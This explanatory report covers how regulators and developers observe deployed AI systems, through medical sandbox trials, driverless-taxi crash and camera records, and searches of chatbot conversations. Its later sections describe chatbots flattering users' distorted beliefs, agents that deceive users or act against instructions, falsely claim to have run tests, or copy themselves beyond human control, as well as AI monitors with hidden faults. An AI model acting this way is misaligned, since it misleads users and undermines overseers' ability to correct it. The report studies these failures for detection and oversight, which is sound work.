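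AI programming tools have improved since then, and METR reported in February 2026 that they probably did speed programmers up. It had trouble measuring the speedup because many participants in its follow-up study held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. As people come to depend on a service, researchers will find it harder to recruit a comparison group willing to give it up.

NIST is still working out how to do such studies well. Keller and colleagues note that many evaluations lack a comparison with people working without AI, and they list how to measure AI's effects on real outcomes in a repeatable way as an open question. In November 2026, NIST asked for public comments on a draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). Uplift is how much AI improves what people can do.

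### What recruited users leave out

A failure is easier to explain when the task is known, but the stakes are usually lower than in ordinary life. NIST asked testers to use their own dietary requirements, so a nut allergy in the meal scenario could be real, but testers did not have to eat the meal. The questionnaire records what testers intended to do but not whether they did it.

Short sessions also miss effects that take time to develop. Schwartz and colleagues acknowledge in the design document that people may find an AI assistant helpful and trustworthy at first, but that over time it may subtly harm their decision-making or privacy. ARIA's pilot could not have observed this because its rules required every application to start each session in the same state and prohibited it from adapting to a user across sessions. The evaluation plan calls long-term modelling of users important but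 leaves it for future evaluations.

Set tasks also exclude unusual uses. Someone with an eating disorder might use a meal planner in ways its developer never considered, but would be unlikely to do so in front of government researchers. Rare failures are easy to miss with so few testers. Even if each of the 19 field testers had completed ten sessions, a failure that occurs once in 1,000 sessions would have had only about a 17% chance of appearing.

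ARIA's designers, Schwartz and colleagues, answer that some realism is worth giving up for control. They argue that stand-in scenarios give more repeatable measurements than observation after release, and let NIST compare different systems on the same tasks. The scenarios also avoid exposing anyone's private data. As a precedent they cite NIST's tests of software that recognises speakers by voice, run regularly since 1996. NIST tested the general task with varying noise, speech length and language, rather than in settings such as banks or call centres, and the designers credit the tests with advances in uses such as telephone banking.

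The precedent suits some risks better than others. Background noise distorts a voice in much the same way whether the caller is a volunteer or a bank customer. But a person's reason for using a chatbot affects what they ask, how carefully they check the answer and whether they come back the next day. Spoilers are a reasonable stand-in for private data when testing whether a chatbot can withhold information, but they reveal less about how people behave when they badly want that information. The designers left it to each round of evaluations to establish how well the scenarios represent the underlying risks.

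The evaluation plan anticipated that those later rounds would be much larger, with hundreds of red teamers and thousands of field testers. NIST's *ARIA Program Overview* scheduled the first full evaluation for spring 2025. The programme's resource page, NIST's *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI*, lists documents from the pilot but none from a full evaluation. In a March 2026 presentation, NIST (2026) described ARIA as providing resources for organisations to evaluate their own systems, and in September it published a planning manual for ARIA-style evaluations.

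Organisations that run their own tests could avoid some of the pilot's limitations. A ministry could ask staff to use a chatbot in their normal work for several weeks, with its memory switched on, and compare their work with that of colleagues who don't have the chatbot. It could also ask every participant about harmful results outside the scenario, a question that NIST put only to red teamers.

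## Live trials supervised by regulators

In a live trial, mistakes affect real customers, patients or staff, unlike in NIST's field tests, where testers planned meals that nobody had to eat. The supervising regulator may be able to intervene. Regulators in Britain have set up two programmes close to this model, and Singapore has paired firms' applications with outside testing. The most detailed results come from Britain's AI Airlock, where testers kept the AI's output out of decisions about patients.

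### The AI Airlock

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medical devices in the UK, created the AI Airlock to find out where medical device rules don't fit AI. About 40 developers applied for the pilot, which ran from April 2024 to March 2025 (MHRA, *AI Airlock Sandbox Pilot Programme Report*, 2025). MHRA chose five; one became insolvent and the other four finished. For the second phase, from April 2025 to March 2026, it chose seven products from 51 applications (MHRA, *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report*, 2026).

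The Airlock has three test environments. In a simulation, regulators, clinicians and developers discuss scenarios at a workshop. In a virtual test, a developer runs the software on stored or synthetic data. A "real-world" test takes place in the setting where people would use the product, but separately from patient care. In the second phase, the "real-world" tests used retrospective or synthetic data, and MHRA stated that they were not clinical investigations.

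This arrangement protected patients without anyone needing the power to reverse a bad decision, but it also means the Airlock provides little evidence about what happens after a doctor acts on an AI's mistake. Four of the seven products in the second phase went only to workshops. The table shows how far some of the projects were from ordinary use.

| Project | What the developer examined | Material | Who used the test output |
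|---|---|---|---|
| TORTUS | An AI note-taker for clinicians | Real and simulated consultations | Nobody |
| FAMOS | A dashboard for monitoring AI that reads chest X-rays | X-rays from two NHS hospital organisations | Recruited readers, outside patient care |
| SmartGuideline | AI answers about clinical guidelines | Questions based on the guidelines | Doctors taking part in a test |
| OncoFlow | AI that summarises cancer records and suggests treatments | 12,000 anonymised hospital reports | Clinicians reviewing the output |
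| AutoImpression | AI summaries of radiology reports | A public research database and invented reports | Radiologists grading the output |
| Nu, Eye2Gene, DeepX AI and Octopath | How rules might apply to each product | Workshop scenarios | Workshop participants |

### SmartGuideline from start to finish

SmartGuideline, made by AutoMedica, answers doctors' questions using guidance from NICE, the body that publishes clinical guidelines for the NHS. AutoMedica joined the pilot to find out whether a language model would stop inventing medical facts if it had to answer from approved documents. In this technique, called retrieval-augmented generation, software finds relevant passages and the model then writes an answer based on them.

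AutoMedica first tested an early version of SmartGuideline in a virtual environment. People checked 413 of its answers and 80 from ChatGPT-4o, a general-purpose model used for comparison. They found no invented content in SmartGuideline's answers and six serious cases in ChatGPT's. However, SmartGuideline failed to answer 35 questions, or 8.5%, while ChatGPT answered all of them.

Many of the questions were about prescribing and side effects, but the early version had access only to NICE guidelines. Strict safety rules also made it perform poorly when a question was worded slightly differently. AutoMedica added some drug information from the British National Formulary, the standard UK reference on medicines, and the results improved.

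In February 2025 doctors tested a later version. Each received a random question and used either SmartGuideline or ChatGPT without knowing which. This time SmartGuideline left five of 436 questions unanswered, compared with three for ChatGPT. Its answers again contained no invented content, while 23 of ChatGPT's did, including wrong or non-existent sources. Wording still affected whether SmartGuideline answered. It could list the "signs that indicate need for referral" for a venous leg ulcer, but gave no answer when asked for the "referral criteria".

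AutoMedica knew that some questions might go unanswered and had planned to count them. The test showed how often this happened and why. A less expected criticism came from a workshop where 19 trainee GPs tried the product. Of those who assessed its answers, 28% saw a potential for bias, but in discussion they mostly blamed the guidelines, which they felt did not always represent diverse populations. A check for invented facts would miss this problem, because an answer that repeats an unrepresentative guideline counts as correct.

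SmartGuideline invented no content in 436 answers, which is encouraging but limited evidence. By the rule of three, that result is compatible with a true rate of invented content of up to about 0.7%. The questions also came from the same guidance that SmartGuideline used, so it usually had the material it needed. A doctor treating someone with several illnesses might ask a question that no guideline answers.

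AutoMedica considered unanswered questions harmless because they gave doctors no information to act on. In a busy clinic, though, a doctor who gets no answer might rely on memory or turn to a general chatbot. A live trial could record what doctors do when the system doesn't answer.

### An AI note-taker on real consultations

TORTUS was closer to ordinary use because clinicians already had the product. It transcribes consultations and drafts clinical notes, which users must review before adding them to a patient's record. Its maker, TORTUS AI, certifies it as a device in the lowest risk class, so no outside body checks how the company monitors it. MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report* (2026) includes the company's account.

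TORTUS AI wanted to know whether invented content could turn a clerical tool into one that influences medical decisions. For example, a draft note might state that a patient had no known exposure to asbestos at work when nobody had discussed it. A doctor who later read the note might be less likely to consider an asbestos-related disease.

The company tested two safeguards already built into the product. The Shell compares a draft with the transcript and any extra information the clinician has typed, then removes or rewrites unsupported statements. The Context Guardrail checks the typed information for instructions outside the product's purpose, such as a request to add a likely diagnosis and treatment plan.

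For the virtual test, staff added their own prompts to simulated consultations. For the real-world test, they built a "shadow run" that processed real consultations in the background with each safeguard on or off. The shadow run did not store the consultations, show them to staff or change the notes that clinicians received.

The software split each draft note into short pieces and looked for evidence for each piece in the consultation. It sent the unsupported pieces to another AI model, GPT-5.2, which judged whether they could affect a diagnosis, a prescription or any other clinical decision. If GPT-5.2 judged that even one piece could, the note counted as having drifted from its purpose. The next table gives the share of notes that drifted.

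| | Neither safeguard | Guardrail only | Shell only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated consultations with added prompts | 56% | 42% | 13% | 10% |
| Real consultations | 39% | 30% | 17% | 20% |

The Shell worked in both settings. The Guardrail's effect on real consultations was less clear. The share of drifted notes fell when the Guardrail was used alone but rose slightly when it was used with the Shell. TORTUS AI also analysed how much of each note had drifted and found no significant effect from the Guardrail in real use.

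TORTUS AI had expected both safeguards to help. It attributes the result to real users rarely trying to manipulate the product. This is plausible, but the company doesn't routinely store what clinicians type, and it separately analysed only 87 consultations that included typed information. If 1 in 100 such consultations contained an improper instruction, a sample of 87 would have had a 58% chance of including at least one. The Guardrail may therefore still be useful against rare misuse.

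MHRA reports that the result left the Airlock's expert committee concerned that manufacturers might design safeguards for rare attacks and miss the variation in everyday use. A firm that had run only the virtual test would have overestimated how much the Guardrail improved ordinary notes.

TORTUS AI had already listed invented content as a concern, and the shadow run confirmed that it occurred in real use. The run was less suited to finding new kinds of failure. GPT-5.2's question about "any other" clinical decision left some room for unexpected problems, but GPT-5.2 received only statements that lacked evidence. The company had considered studying omissions but dropped them to keep the analysis manageable, so a draft that left out a patient's chest pain could pass.

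The figures also describe drafts before a clinician has reviewed them, so they don't show how many errors reached patients' records. Workshop participants suggested recording how long clinicians spend on each review, to detect over-reliance. The shadow run could not measure review time for its test versions because no clinician saw them.

TORTUS AI also did not compare its drafts with notes clinicians had written unaided. With both safeguards on, the consultation supported 98.9% of the text in an average note. Some members of the expert committee wanted fewer than one error in 100, but clinicians admitted they could not guarantee such accuracy themselves. A fair comparison would also have to consider how serious each error is, since a wrong drug dose matters more than an invented remark about a patient's hobby.

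Even a small error rate produces many errors in a widely used service. As part of the project, TORTUS AI sorted 53,681 consultations from a single week by medical specialty. If 20% of the drafts from those consultations contained a statement that could affect care, clinicians would have had about 10,700 such drafts to correct that week. TORTUS AI reported that the trial led to no change in its product, although it can now use the shadow run for further research.

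### Over-reliance and misleading measures

Newton's Tree, a company that monitors medical AI, used its FAMOS dashboard to look for over-reliance on AI among doctors and radiographers. The dashboard tracks the quality of the AI's input images, changes in its output, and how often people agree with it. The company recruited four people in Leeds and four in Glasgow to read chest X-rays with AI. According to the MHRA, the project reviewed 180 reports across the two sites.

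Agreement with the AI rose over time in Glasgow but stayed fairly stable in Leeds. The Glasgow readers were all trainees, and some of their sessions were at night or early in the morning. Three of the four Leeds readers had more than ten years' experience, and all four worked normal hours. Fatigue and inexperience could therefore have made the Glasgow readers more reliant on the AI.

However, agreement may have risen only because the readers had learned that the AI was usually right, and in such a small group one person could have caused much of the change.

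Newton's Tree was already looking for over-reliance, but its dashboard also showed that the Glasgow data fell into four clusters, probably because the images came from four hospitals. Glasgow's X-rays also had twice as many visual flaws as those from Leeds. An average for the whole organisation could hide a fault that affected only one hospital's images.

Philips found that automatic scoring could reward the wrong behaviour. The company had a language model score summaries of radiology reports, then asked two radiologists to check the scores. The model gave higher scores to summaries that included recommendations, even inappropriate ones. Some summaries recommended surgery, which the radiologists considered beyond what a radiologist would usually suggest. Each radiologist also checked the model's 70 completeness scores, and they disagreed in 49 of their 140 judgements (35%). A developer who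 relied on the model's scores might have made the product worse for its users.

This was a desk study with no live patients, but the result matters for any observation site that uses one AI model to monitor another, because the monitor can have faults that nobody thought to look for. NHS England, which entered the second phase with a tool for summarising hospital stays, also concluded that an AI judge was not enough unless clinicians checked its standards.

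Measures based on human judgement can mislead too. Participants at a workshop heard that Octopath's cancer software found 32% more dividing cells than pathologists, and that chemical staining supported many of the extra detections. Evaluators who treated the pathologists' count as the truth would mark correct detections as errors. The developer of PANProfiler, which also analyses tissue samples, proposed measuring how often the software gives a result definite enough to replace a laboratory test, because accurate results save a hospital little work if they come only in easy cases.

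A workshop on Nu, a health coach in a weight-loss app, showed why evaluators should examine a whole application. Numan, which makes the app, was considering letting Nu remember past conversations and explain blood test results. Participants were comfortable with general lifestyle advice, but they thought the product looked more like a medical device once they considered test results, long-term memory and personal advice together. This was a prediction, because the service they were discussing did not yet exist.

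### How to set up a realistic test

*How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?*, published by Singapore's AI Safety Institute in July 2026, advises people who test complete applications and helps explain what these tests included and left out. A model that does well on general benchmarks may still fail once a company connects it to the company's own data, filters and tools.

Evaluators of a shop's chatbot that can answer questions and issue refunds should use it as customers do. If customers use the shop's app, evaluators who connect directly to the underlying model will miss faults in the app. The forgetful version of Claude Code had faults of this kind.

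The test version should also have the same tools and filters. The chatbot might describe the refund policy correctly and then refund the wrong order, or tell a customer it has issued a refund when it hasn't, so evaluators need to compare what it says with what happened in the payment system. They should also test what it does when a tool is unavailable or returns a badly formatted result.

Tests should also account for what a chatbot remembers from earlier conversations. Suppose a customer asked about a damaged lamp last week and now writes, "I'd like my money back." A chatbot that remembers the earlier conversation might refund the lamp, even if the customer means a chair that arrived this morning. Evaluators would never see this mistake if they started every test with an empty memory, as NIST's ARIA pilot did.

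The test must not affect live systems in unintended ways, so evaluators can connect the chatbot to a copy of the payment system that responds like the original but moves no money. The copy must be built carefully, because one that always responds instantly could hide faults that appear when the real system is slow.

Singapore AISI recommends examining the system's components and logs when a test fails. If a chatbot reveals another customer's address, for example, the evaluators should find out whether a tool supplied the wrong record or an output filter failed to block it. Some failures, such as this one, may be unacceptable however well the chatbot does otherwise. For less serious failures, evaluators can compare the chatbot with its previous version or with human staff.

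By these standards, the TORTUS shadow run had realistic inputs and safeguards, since it used real consultations and the product's own software, but it left out the clinician's response. SmartGuideline's test included doctors but gave them prepared questions. A realistic copy of a service can therefore still lack the part of ordinary use where a problem arises.

Singapore AISI cites the country's Global AI Assurance Pilot and the sandbox that followed it as practical demonstrations of its advice. It reports no test results from either, so its guidance supports the reasoning for testing whole applications but doesn't show how often such tests find unexpected faults.

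### AI Live Testing in financial services

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms in the UK, began working with the first firms in its AI Live Testing programme in October 2025. The FCA (2025) planned for two groups of about five to ten firms each. A separate scheme, the Supercharged Sandbox, serves firms that are still experimenting.

The second group started testing in April 2026 and will finish by the end of the year, according to the FCA (2026). It has eight members, including Barclays, Experian, UBS and Lloyds Banking Group's Scottish Widows, as listed in FX News Group's *Barclays, Experian, Lloyds, and UBS chosen by FCA to live test AI* (2026). Smaller firms such as Coadjute and Palindrome are also taking part.

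The programme focuses on services for ordinary customers. Digital Watch's *FCA launches AI Live Testing for UK financial firms* (2025) mentions help with debt, financial advice, complaints, and decisions about spending and saving. These services suit a live trial because their consequences may take time to appear. A customer might like an AI's suggested repayment plan but miss a payment three months later. An evaluator who had only the conversation would record that the customer was satisfied and would not know about the missed payment.

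The firms receive advice from the FCA and its technical partner, Advai, a company that tests AI systems. The FCA (2025) describes Advai as a provider of independent technical evidence, but Advai also helps participants develop their applications, so it may assess systems it has helped to improve. Its help could make the services safer, but an evaluator with no role in their development would be better placed to judge the results.

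Before the trials began, the FCA consulted firms, academics, civil society groups and testing specialists. It received 67 responses (FCA, 2025). Respondents' concerns included poor data, the difficulty of running AI systems, and a lack of information about models bought from other companies (A&O Shearman, *UK FCA publishes feedback statement on AI live testing service*).

These were worries about what might go wrong, not findings from the trials. The FCA planned to publish a report on good and poor practice in 2026 and an evaluation of the programme in the first quarter of 2027. To judge AI Live Testing as a way to observe AI services, readers of the evaluation will need to know how many customers each service reached, which faults the firms found, and whether customers, staff or automatic monitors noticed them first. It would also help to know whether the FCA or a firm stopped any test early.

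### Can the results be trusted?

Firms volunteer for these programmes, and regulators choose among them. For the Airlock pilot, the MHRA favoured developers that were ready to start and had their own data and test environments. Participants hoped to gain legitimacy and publicity. A careless company would have less reason to apply and would be less likely to be selected.

Few applicants had a service in ordinary use. In the second phase, 68% of applications were for working prototypes or products at a pre-clinical stage, and only 14% were for products already on the market. The MHRA could therefore learn a lot about the questions developers face before release, but had fewer opportunities to observe established habits.

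The MHRA describes the case studies as illustrative, not as a survey of medical AI. Even a careful volunteer can still provide useful evidence about the rest of the market. If a company with two safeguards finds potentially harmful statements in 20% of its draft notes, a regulator has good reason to examine competitors that lack those safeguards.

Regulators may also become advocates for the products or the trials. MHRA presents the Airlock as part of the government's plan to make the NHS the most AI-enabled health system in the world. The FCA has told the Prime Minister that it will rely on existing regulations rather than add new ones for AI. Officials with these goals may be reluctant to publicise a trial that goes badly. In the Airlock, officials also helped design the tests and met the pilot's developers at least once a week, which could make it harder to criticise them.

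In response, MHRA can point out that members of the pilot's expert committee and governance board had to sign confidentiality agreements and declare their interests. One stakeholder interviewed about the pilot said the committee and the Airlock team acted as a "firewall" between the stakeholder's side and the companies, which helped preserve independence. But the Airlock team worked closely with the companies, and the board in the second phase included industry representatives. Close contact also has benefits, because developers may be more willing to discuss faults with officials they trust.

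The developers produced most of the evidence. MHRA advised on the second phase's tests, but the companies ran them and analysed the results. In the pilot, MHRA did not have access to the test data. It considered this appropriate because the aim was to explore problems with regulation, not to decide whether a product met the legal requirements. MHRA's *How the AI Airlock is charting a path for regulating AI* (2025) cautions that the tests are only a snapshot of each developer's wider work.

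Summaries of the results can omit these caveats. The detailed account of FAMOS says that the interim findings "may suggest" a susceptibility to over-reliance in Glasgow, and warns that one reader might be responsible. The summary at the front of the same MHRA report draws on the same evidence but says that the pilot "identified a pattern of over-reliance". This stronger wording supports MHRA's case for more monitoring.

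TORTUS AI had a commercial interest in its results too. It concluded that all AI note-takers should consider a system for reducing invented content, and it already had one. But it published the disappointing result for its Guardrail and acknowledged that its product could drift into a higher risk class. A company that wanted only publicity would probably have left both out.

MHRA commissioned outside evaluations of both phases. For the pilot, researchers from the University of Nottingham, led by Carl Macrae, interviewed 25 people in 29 sessions and observed meetings. They found that participants valued the open collaboration but wanted more time, and they identified a tension between independent criticism and constructive help. Their feedback throughout the pilot helped MHRA improve the programme but also involved the researchers in its development.

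The research agency Woodnewton evaluated the second phase and reported strong satisfaction with the programme. Participants most consistently asked for clearer regulatory guidance based on the Airlock's findings. Some found the workshops too theoretical or felt that people with more regulatory expertise dominated them. Technical experts thought testing should last 6 to 12 months, compared with about five in the second phase.

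Both evaluations examined how the Airlock was run, but neither repeated the developers' tests. An independent group could repeat them without taking over a whole trial. For TORTUS, clinicians unconnected to the company could, with patients' permission, compare a random sample of notes with the transcripts and look for omissions as well as invented content. Their findings would show what the automatic judge had missed, and the MHRA could publish them next to the company's own account.

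## What records of services in open use have revealed

Developers in the AI Airlock planned their tests and finished them within months. Observation of a service in open use is unplanned, but many more people use the service and the records keep growing. Driverless taxis are a well-documented example because they operate in public view and their operators must report crashes.

### What driverless taxi companies must report

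In the US, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) collects crash reports under a Standing General Order first issued in 2021. *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), NHTSA's May notice seeking approval to continue the collection for another three years, explains the current rules. The order names the companies that must report and covers crashes on public roads in which an automated driving system was in use during the crash or the 30 seconds before it.

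A company has five days to report a crash if someone dies or goes to hospital, an airbag opens, a car hits a pedestrian or other vulnerable road user, or a vehicle has to be towed away. Less serious crashes go into a monthly report if the damage probably exceeds $1,000, if the driverless car was the only vehicle involved, or if it hit another vehicle or an object. Companies must report even crashes they have only read about in the news and have not verified.

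NHTSA's order covers only crashes that involve a physical impact, so a driverless car that runs a red light without hitting anything does not have to appear in the reports. NHTSA declined to add near misses because they would increase the reporting burden, and it kept the order unchanged after receiving fourteen comments.

The reports also do not give crash rates. According to NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, companies do not have to submit the number of vehicles they operate or the miles those vehicles travel. A company that reports many crashes may have many cars, or better equipment for detecting crashes. Companies can also ask NHTSA to keep three parts of a report confidential, including the description of what happened. When the government amended the order in 2025, Consumer Reports welcomed the decision to keep it in *Transportation Department keeps in place vital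 car crash reporting program*, but objected that the amended order dropped some earlier requirements and did little about under-reporting.

California's permits have produced a separate set of records. For years, companies testing self-driving cars there had to report collisions to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles within ten days and count "disengagements", the times when the software gave up control or a safety driver took over. The counts covered testing rather than commercial service, and they were a poor basis for comparing companies, which tested on different roads and intervened in different circumstances. A state law that took effect in July 2026 lets police issue a notice to the company when a driverless car breaks a traffic rule. These notices can record dangerous driving that does not end in a crash, if an officer sees it.

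### How bus cameras revealed a fault

On 22 September 2025, a Waymo driverless taxi stopped for a school bus in Atlanta and then drove around it, close to children who were getting off. The bus's red lights were flashing and its stop arm, a folding sign on its side, was extended. News coverage led NHTSA to open an investigation on 17 October. Its opening document, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), lists only that incident, taken from the press, with no complaints and no manufacturer reports. Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, so the investigators thought similar incidents had probably happened before.

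The Austin Independent School District in Texas put cameras on all 519 of its buses in 2024 to catch drivers who pass them illegally, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. Software picks out likely violations, and staff at the camera company discard the doubtful ones. The district's police then review the rest and mail a citation to the vehicle's owner, as FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* explains.

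The district looked for Waymo cars in its footage only after hearing about Atlanta. Its assistant police chief, Travis Pickford, says in FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times* that bus drivers had not reported any problem with the cars. The cameras had recorded violations since the first week of classes in August.

| Date | Waymo violations recorded in Austin since August 2025 | What Waymo had done |
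|---|---|---|
| 5 November 2025 | 14 | Told the district that software updates were in place |
| 20 November 2025 | 19 | Finished updating its cars three days earlier |
| Early December 2025 | 20 | Decided to file a recall |
| Mid-January 2026 | 24 | Filed the recall in December |

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) explains the fault. Waymo had designed its cars to avoid blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release dated 20 August, which reached most of the cars in mid-September, changed how they predict what other road users will do. As a result, the software could classify a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car could then drive on to clear the path.

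Passing a stopped school bus was an obvious risk, but the cause was an unforeseen interaction between a behaviour meant to get the vehicle out of a bus's way and a change in prediction. A test of the new predictions alone could easily have missed the problem.

Waymo's own records also revealed the problem. The company's monitoring picked up a car on 22 September that slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then continued, although Waymo only later recognised this as the first known case. In October, its engineers investigated a rise in such events and found the cause. But without the bus cameras, whose owner had no stake in the taxi service, the public would have had to rely on Waymo's account of the size of the problem. The cameras gave the district a count that Waymo did not control, and the district could continue counting after Waymo announced a fix.

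### Why the violations continued

Waymo installed the fix in stages between 5 and 17 November. Austin ISD recorded five more violations after Waymo's reassuring letter of 5 November, and in one of them a car passed a bus while a student was still in the road. In a letter to Waymo dated 20 November, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), the district reported an average of 1.5 violations a week and demanded that Waymo stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3:00 to 7:00 p.m. until the company could guarantee compliance.

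Some of those five cars may not have received the fix yet, so the letter alone does not prove that the fix failed. Waymo disagreed with the district's assessment of the risk and refused to stop. The head of NHTSA's defects office then cited the district's count of 19 incidents in an email to Waymo (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*) and asked whether the company had stopped operating at those times, whether it had a fix, and whether it planned a recall.

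In early December, Waymo said that the update had made its cars better than human drivers in such situations, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The recall, filed on 10 December, covered 3,067 vehicles. None had to go to a garage, because Waymo owned them all and had already updated them.

At about the same time, the district lent Waymo a parking lot and seven buses of different makes for a four-hour test with two cars. School Transportation News reports that two or three more violations followed the test. The lot was a small testbed with real buses and taxis, but it had no traffic or children, and the test was short. If the cars passed a bus illegally in 1 of every 1,000 encounters and approached the parked buses 200 times during the test, there would have been only an 18% chance of seeing even one violation.

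The violations also had more than one cause. The National Transportation Safety Board, an independent federal investigator, describes one case in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car travelling towards a school bus in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for it. The car sent a human helper in Michigan a question about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The helper answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. A software update that stops the car from acting to avoid blocking the bus would not correct a helper's wrong answer.

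The bus's cameras could show that the car had passed, but investigators needed Waymo's record of the question and the helper's reply to find out why. With only one of these records, an observation site could have shown either that something had gone wrong or that a helper had answered a question, but not how the two were connected.

Waymo links 12 citations, all from between 25 September and 14 November, to the fault that led to its recall. The district's 19 cases began in August, before most of the cars had the faulty software, which also suggests other causes. The fix may still have helped. Austin recorded five more cases in the eight weeks after 20 November, compared with 19 in the first three months of the school year, though the later period included the winter holidays.

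The NTSB added another instance of a Waymo vehicle passing a school bus, on 25 March, to its case, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*. It had not determined a cause when it published its preliminary account. Waymo says it has received no school-bus citation since March, according to St-Pierre (2026) in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*. That is encouraging, but schools close in summer, and a car gets a citation only if a camera or an officer catches it.

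In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the recall had worked, covering 2,895 vehicles. Most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the fix, according to a Reuters story in Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The fix therefore did not end the problem, but this does not show that the rate of violations rose, because the period after the fix was longer. *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), a post on the blog Bot Mutiny, notes that NHTSA withheld the total number of incidents from the public filing, so outsiders cannot calculate the rate.

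Human drivers illegally pass Austin's stopped school buses a little over 7,000 times a year by the district's count, compared with 24 violations by Waymo's cars. In the January incident, five of the six vehicles that passed the bus had human drivers. Waymo may be right that its cars do better, but we can't tell from these totals without knowing how many times each kind of driver met a stopped bus. A fault in shared software also differs from one driver's carelessness, because every car running that software may repeat it.

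None of the bus violations involved a collision, so none had to appear in the federal crash reports. Austin's cameras recorded the same dangerous manoeuvre two dozen times before it hurt anyone. The federal reporting order works well for detecting harm that has already happened. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) records that a crash report prompted an investigation within days of a Waymo car striking a child near a school in Santa Monica, California, in January 2026.

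Few other dangers are routinely recorded on camera. In July 2026, the head of NHTSA told self-driving companies to deal quickly with a "clear pattern" of interference with emergency vehicles (Claims Journal, *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says*, 2026). In November, Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles because some had entered closed freeway lanes or failed to stay stopped when police signalled by hand (Rivers, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026). Fire and roadworks crews can complain, but they do not record every passing car and check it against the law, as Austin's buses do.

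### Searching private conversations

Only the user and the companies that run the service can see a conversation with a chatbot, whereas anyone on the street can film a driverless taxi. Developers store far more conversations than their staff could read. Many concern illness, money or family, and users would not want a stranger to read them.

Anthropic's Clio deals with both difficulties by letting staff study groups of conversations instead of individual ones. A model summarises each conversation, leaving out names and other identifying details. Software groups similar summaries, and a model writes a title and description for each group. Clio drops groups with too few users or conversations and also checks the descriptions for private details. An analyst can learn that many people want help with a particular tax form without seeing anyone's tax return.

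Grouping conversations can expose behaviour that looks innocent in any one of them. Anthropic used Clio to find a network of accounts that sent similarly worded requests to produce spam for search engines. But dropping small groups to protect privacy also removes some of the rarest failures. If a chatbot gave the same dangerous advice to three people, their conversations might never form a group large enough for an analyst to see. Stronger privacy protection therefore makes rare faults harder to find, unless staff are allowed to open individual conversations in defined circumstances.

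A January 2026 study by Sharma, McCain and colleagues, *Who's in Charge?*, applied this kind of private analysis to about 1.5 million Claude conversations. They looked for exchanges in which Claude might leave people with false beliefs, make moral judgements for them or steer them into actions that did not reflect their own values. Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which Claude could reinforce a distorted view of reality, occurred in about 1 in 1,300 conversations. For instance, a user might describe an elaborate persecution theory and Claude might enthusiastically confirm it.

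Users tended to rate the potentially harmful conversations more favourably than others. A company that waited for complaints, or a field test that relied on satisfaction scores, would therefore miss much of this behaviour. The study used an AI model to judge the potential for harm and did not measure what happened to the users. To find out whether someone acted on a false belief, researchers would have to contact them or have some record of what they did afterwards, but Clio is designed to prevent analysts from identifying anyone.

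Clio groups conversations by subject, while the search Sheahan describes at OpenAI starts from users' reactions. The two methods would find different problems, so a site could use both.

Stored conversations can be used to test the next version of a service. Williams and colleagues, for example, had new models answer messages from real ChatGPT users. Because two models can answer the same messages, a difference between their answers cannot come from a change in who is using the service. The messages also contain the misspellings, missing context and odd requests that test writers tend to leave out.

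A replay ends after the new answer because the real user is no longer there to respond. It will miss problems that build up over several exchanges, such as a chatbot drawing someone further into a delusion. It can also be inaccurate when a model uses tools, as it was in the forecast for "calculator hacking". For an AI agent, a faithful replay needs copies of the files, websites and programs that the agent could reach at the time, and few operators will have saved all of these.

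### Searching public posts and incident databases

People outside the companies can search for what users choose to publish. Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026), in *Signals in the Noise*, examined how investigators could use public information to detect AI systems operating outside human control. They reviewed earlier research, interviewed 14 specialists in fields such as cybersecurity and human-rights investigations, and described 12 kinds of trace that such a system might leave.

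They considered conversations posted by users easy to collect and highly informative. An AI system copying itself to other computers would be more alarming, but they thought outsiders had little chance of detecting this unless a regulator gave them access to company data. They gave little weight to activity that continues at an inhuman pace, because it is easy to imitate.

The Loss of Control Observatory, a project of the British think tank Centre for Long-Term Resilience, conducted the main search of posted conversations. For *Scheming in the Wild* (2026), its researchers collected more than 180,000 conversations shared on the social network X between October 2025 and March 2026. They identified nearly 700 incidents in which an AI system appeared to deceive its user or act against instructions. The monthly number of incidents rose almost fivefold over the period.

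These numbers cannot give a failure rate, because the number of unshared conversations is unknown and the shared ones differ greatly from ordinary use. People share a conversation because it is funny, impressive or disturbing. The rise could mean that models were behaving worse, that more people were giving agents control of their computers, or that users had become more interested in posting such stories. Probably all three contributed, but the posts do not show how much each did.

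Some reports will also be false. A user can edit a screenshot or leave out the instruction that caused the behaviour. An honest user may mistake an ordinary error for deception, for example when an agent loses track of its work and says it has run a test when it hasn't. Investigators can check a complete log against the files the agent changed, but they can verify very little from a screenshot of its last message.

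Some failures are also publicised more than others. Programmers use agents heavily and like to discuss them online, so a post about an agent deleting a folder may reach thousands of readers. A care-home resident who receives bad advice from a chatbot is unlikely to post the transcript, and a company whose agent damages an internal system may prefer to keep quiet. A testbed that used public posts to decide what to examine would focus too much on programming tools and too little on services for people who seldom post.

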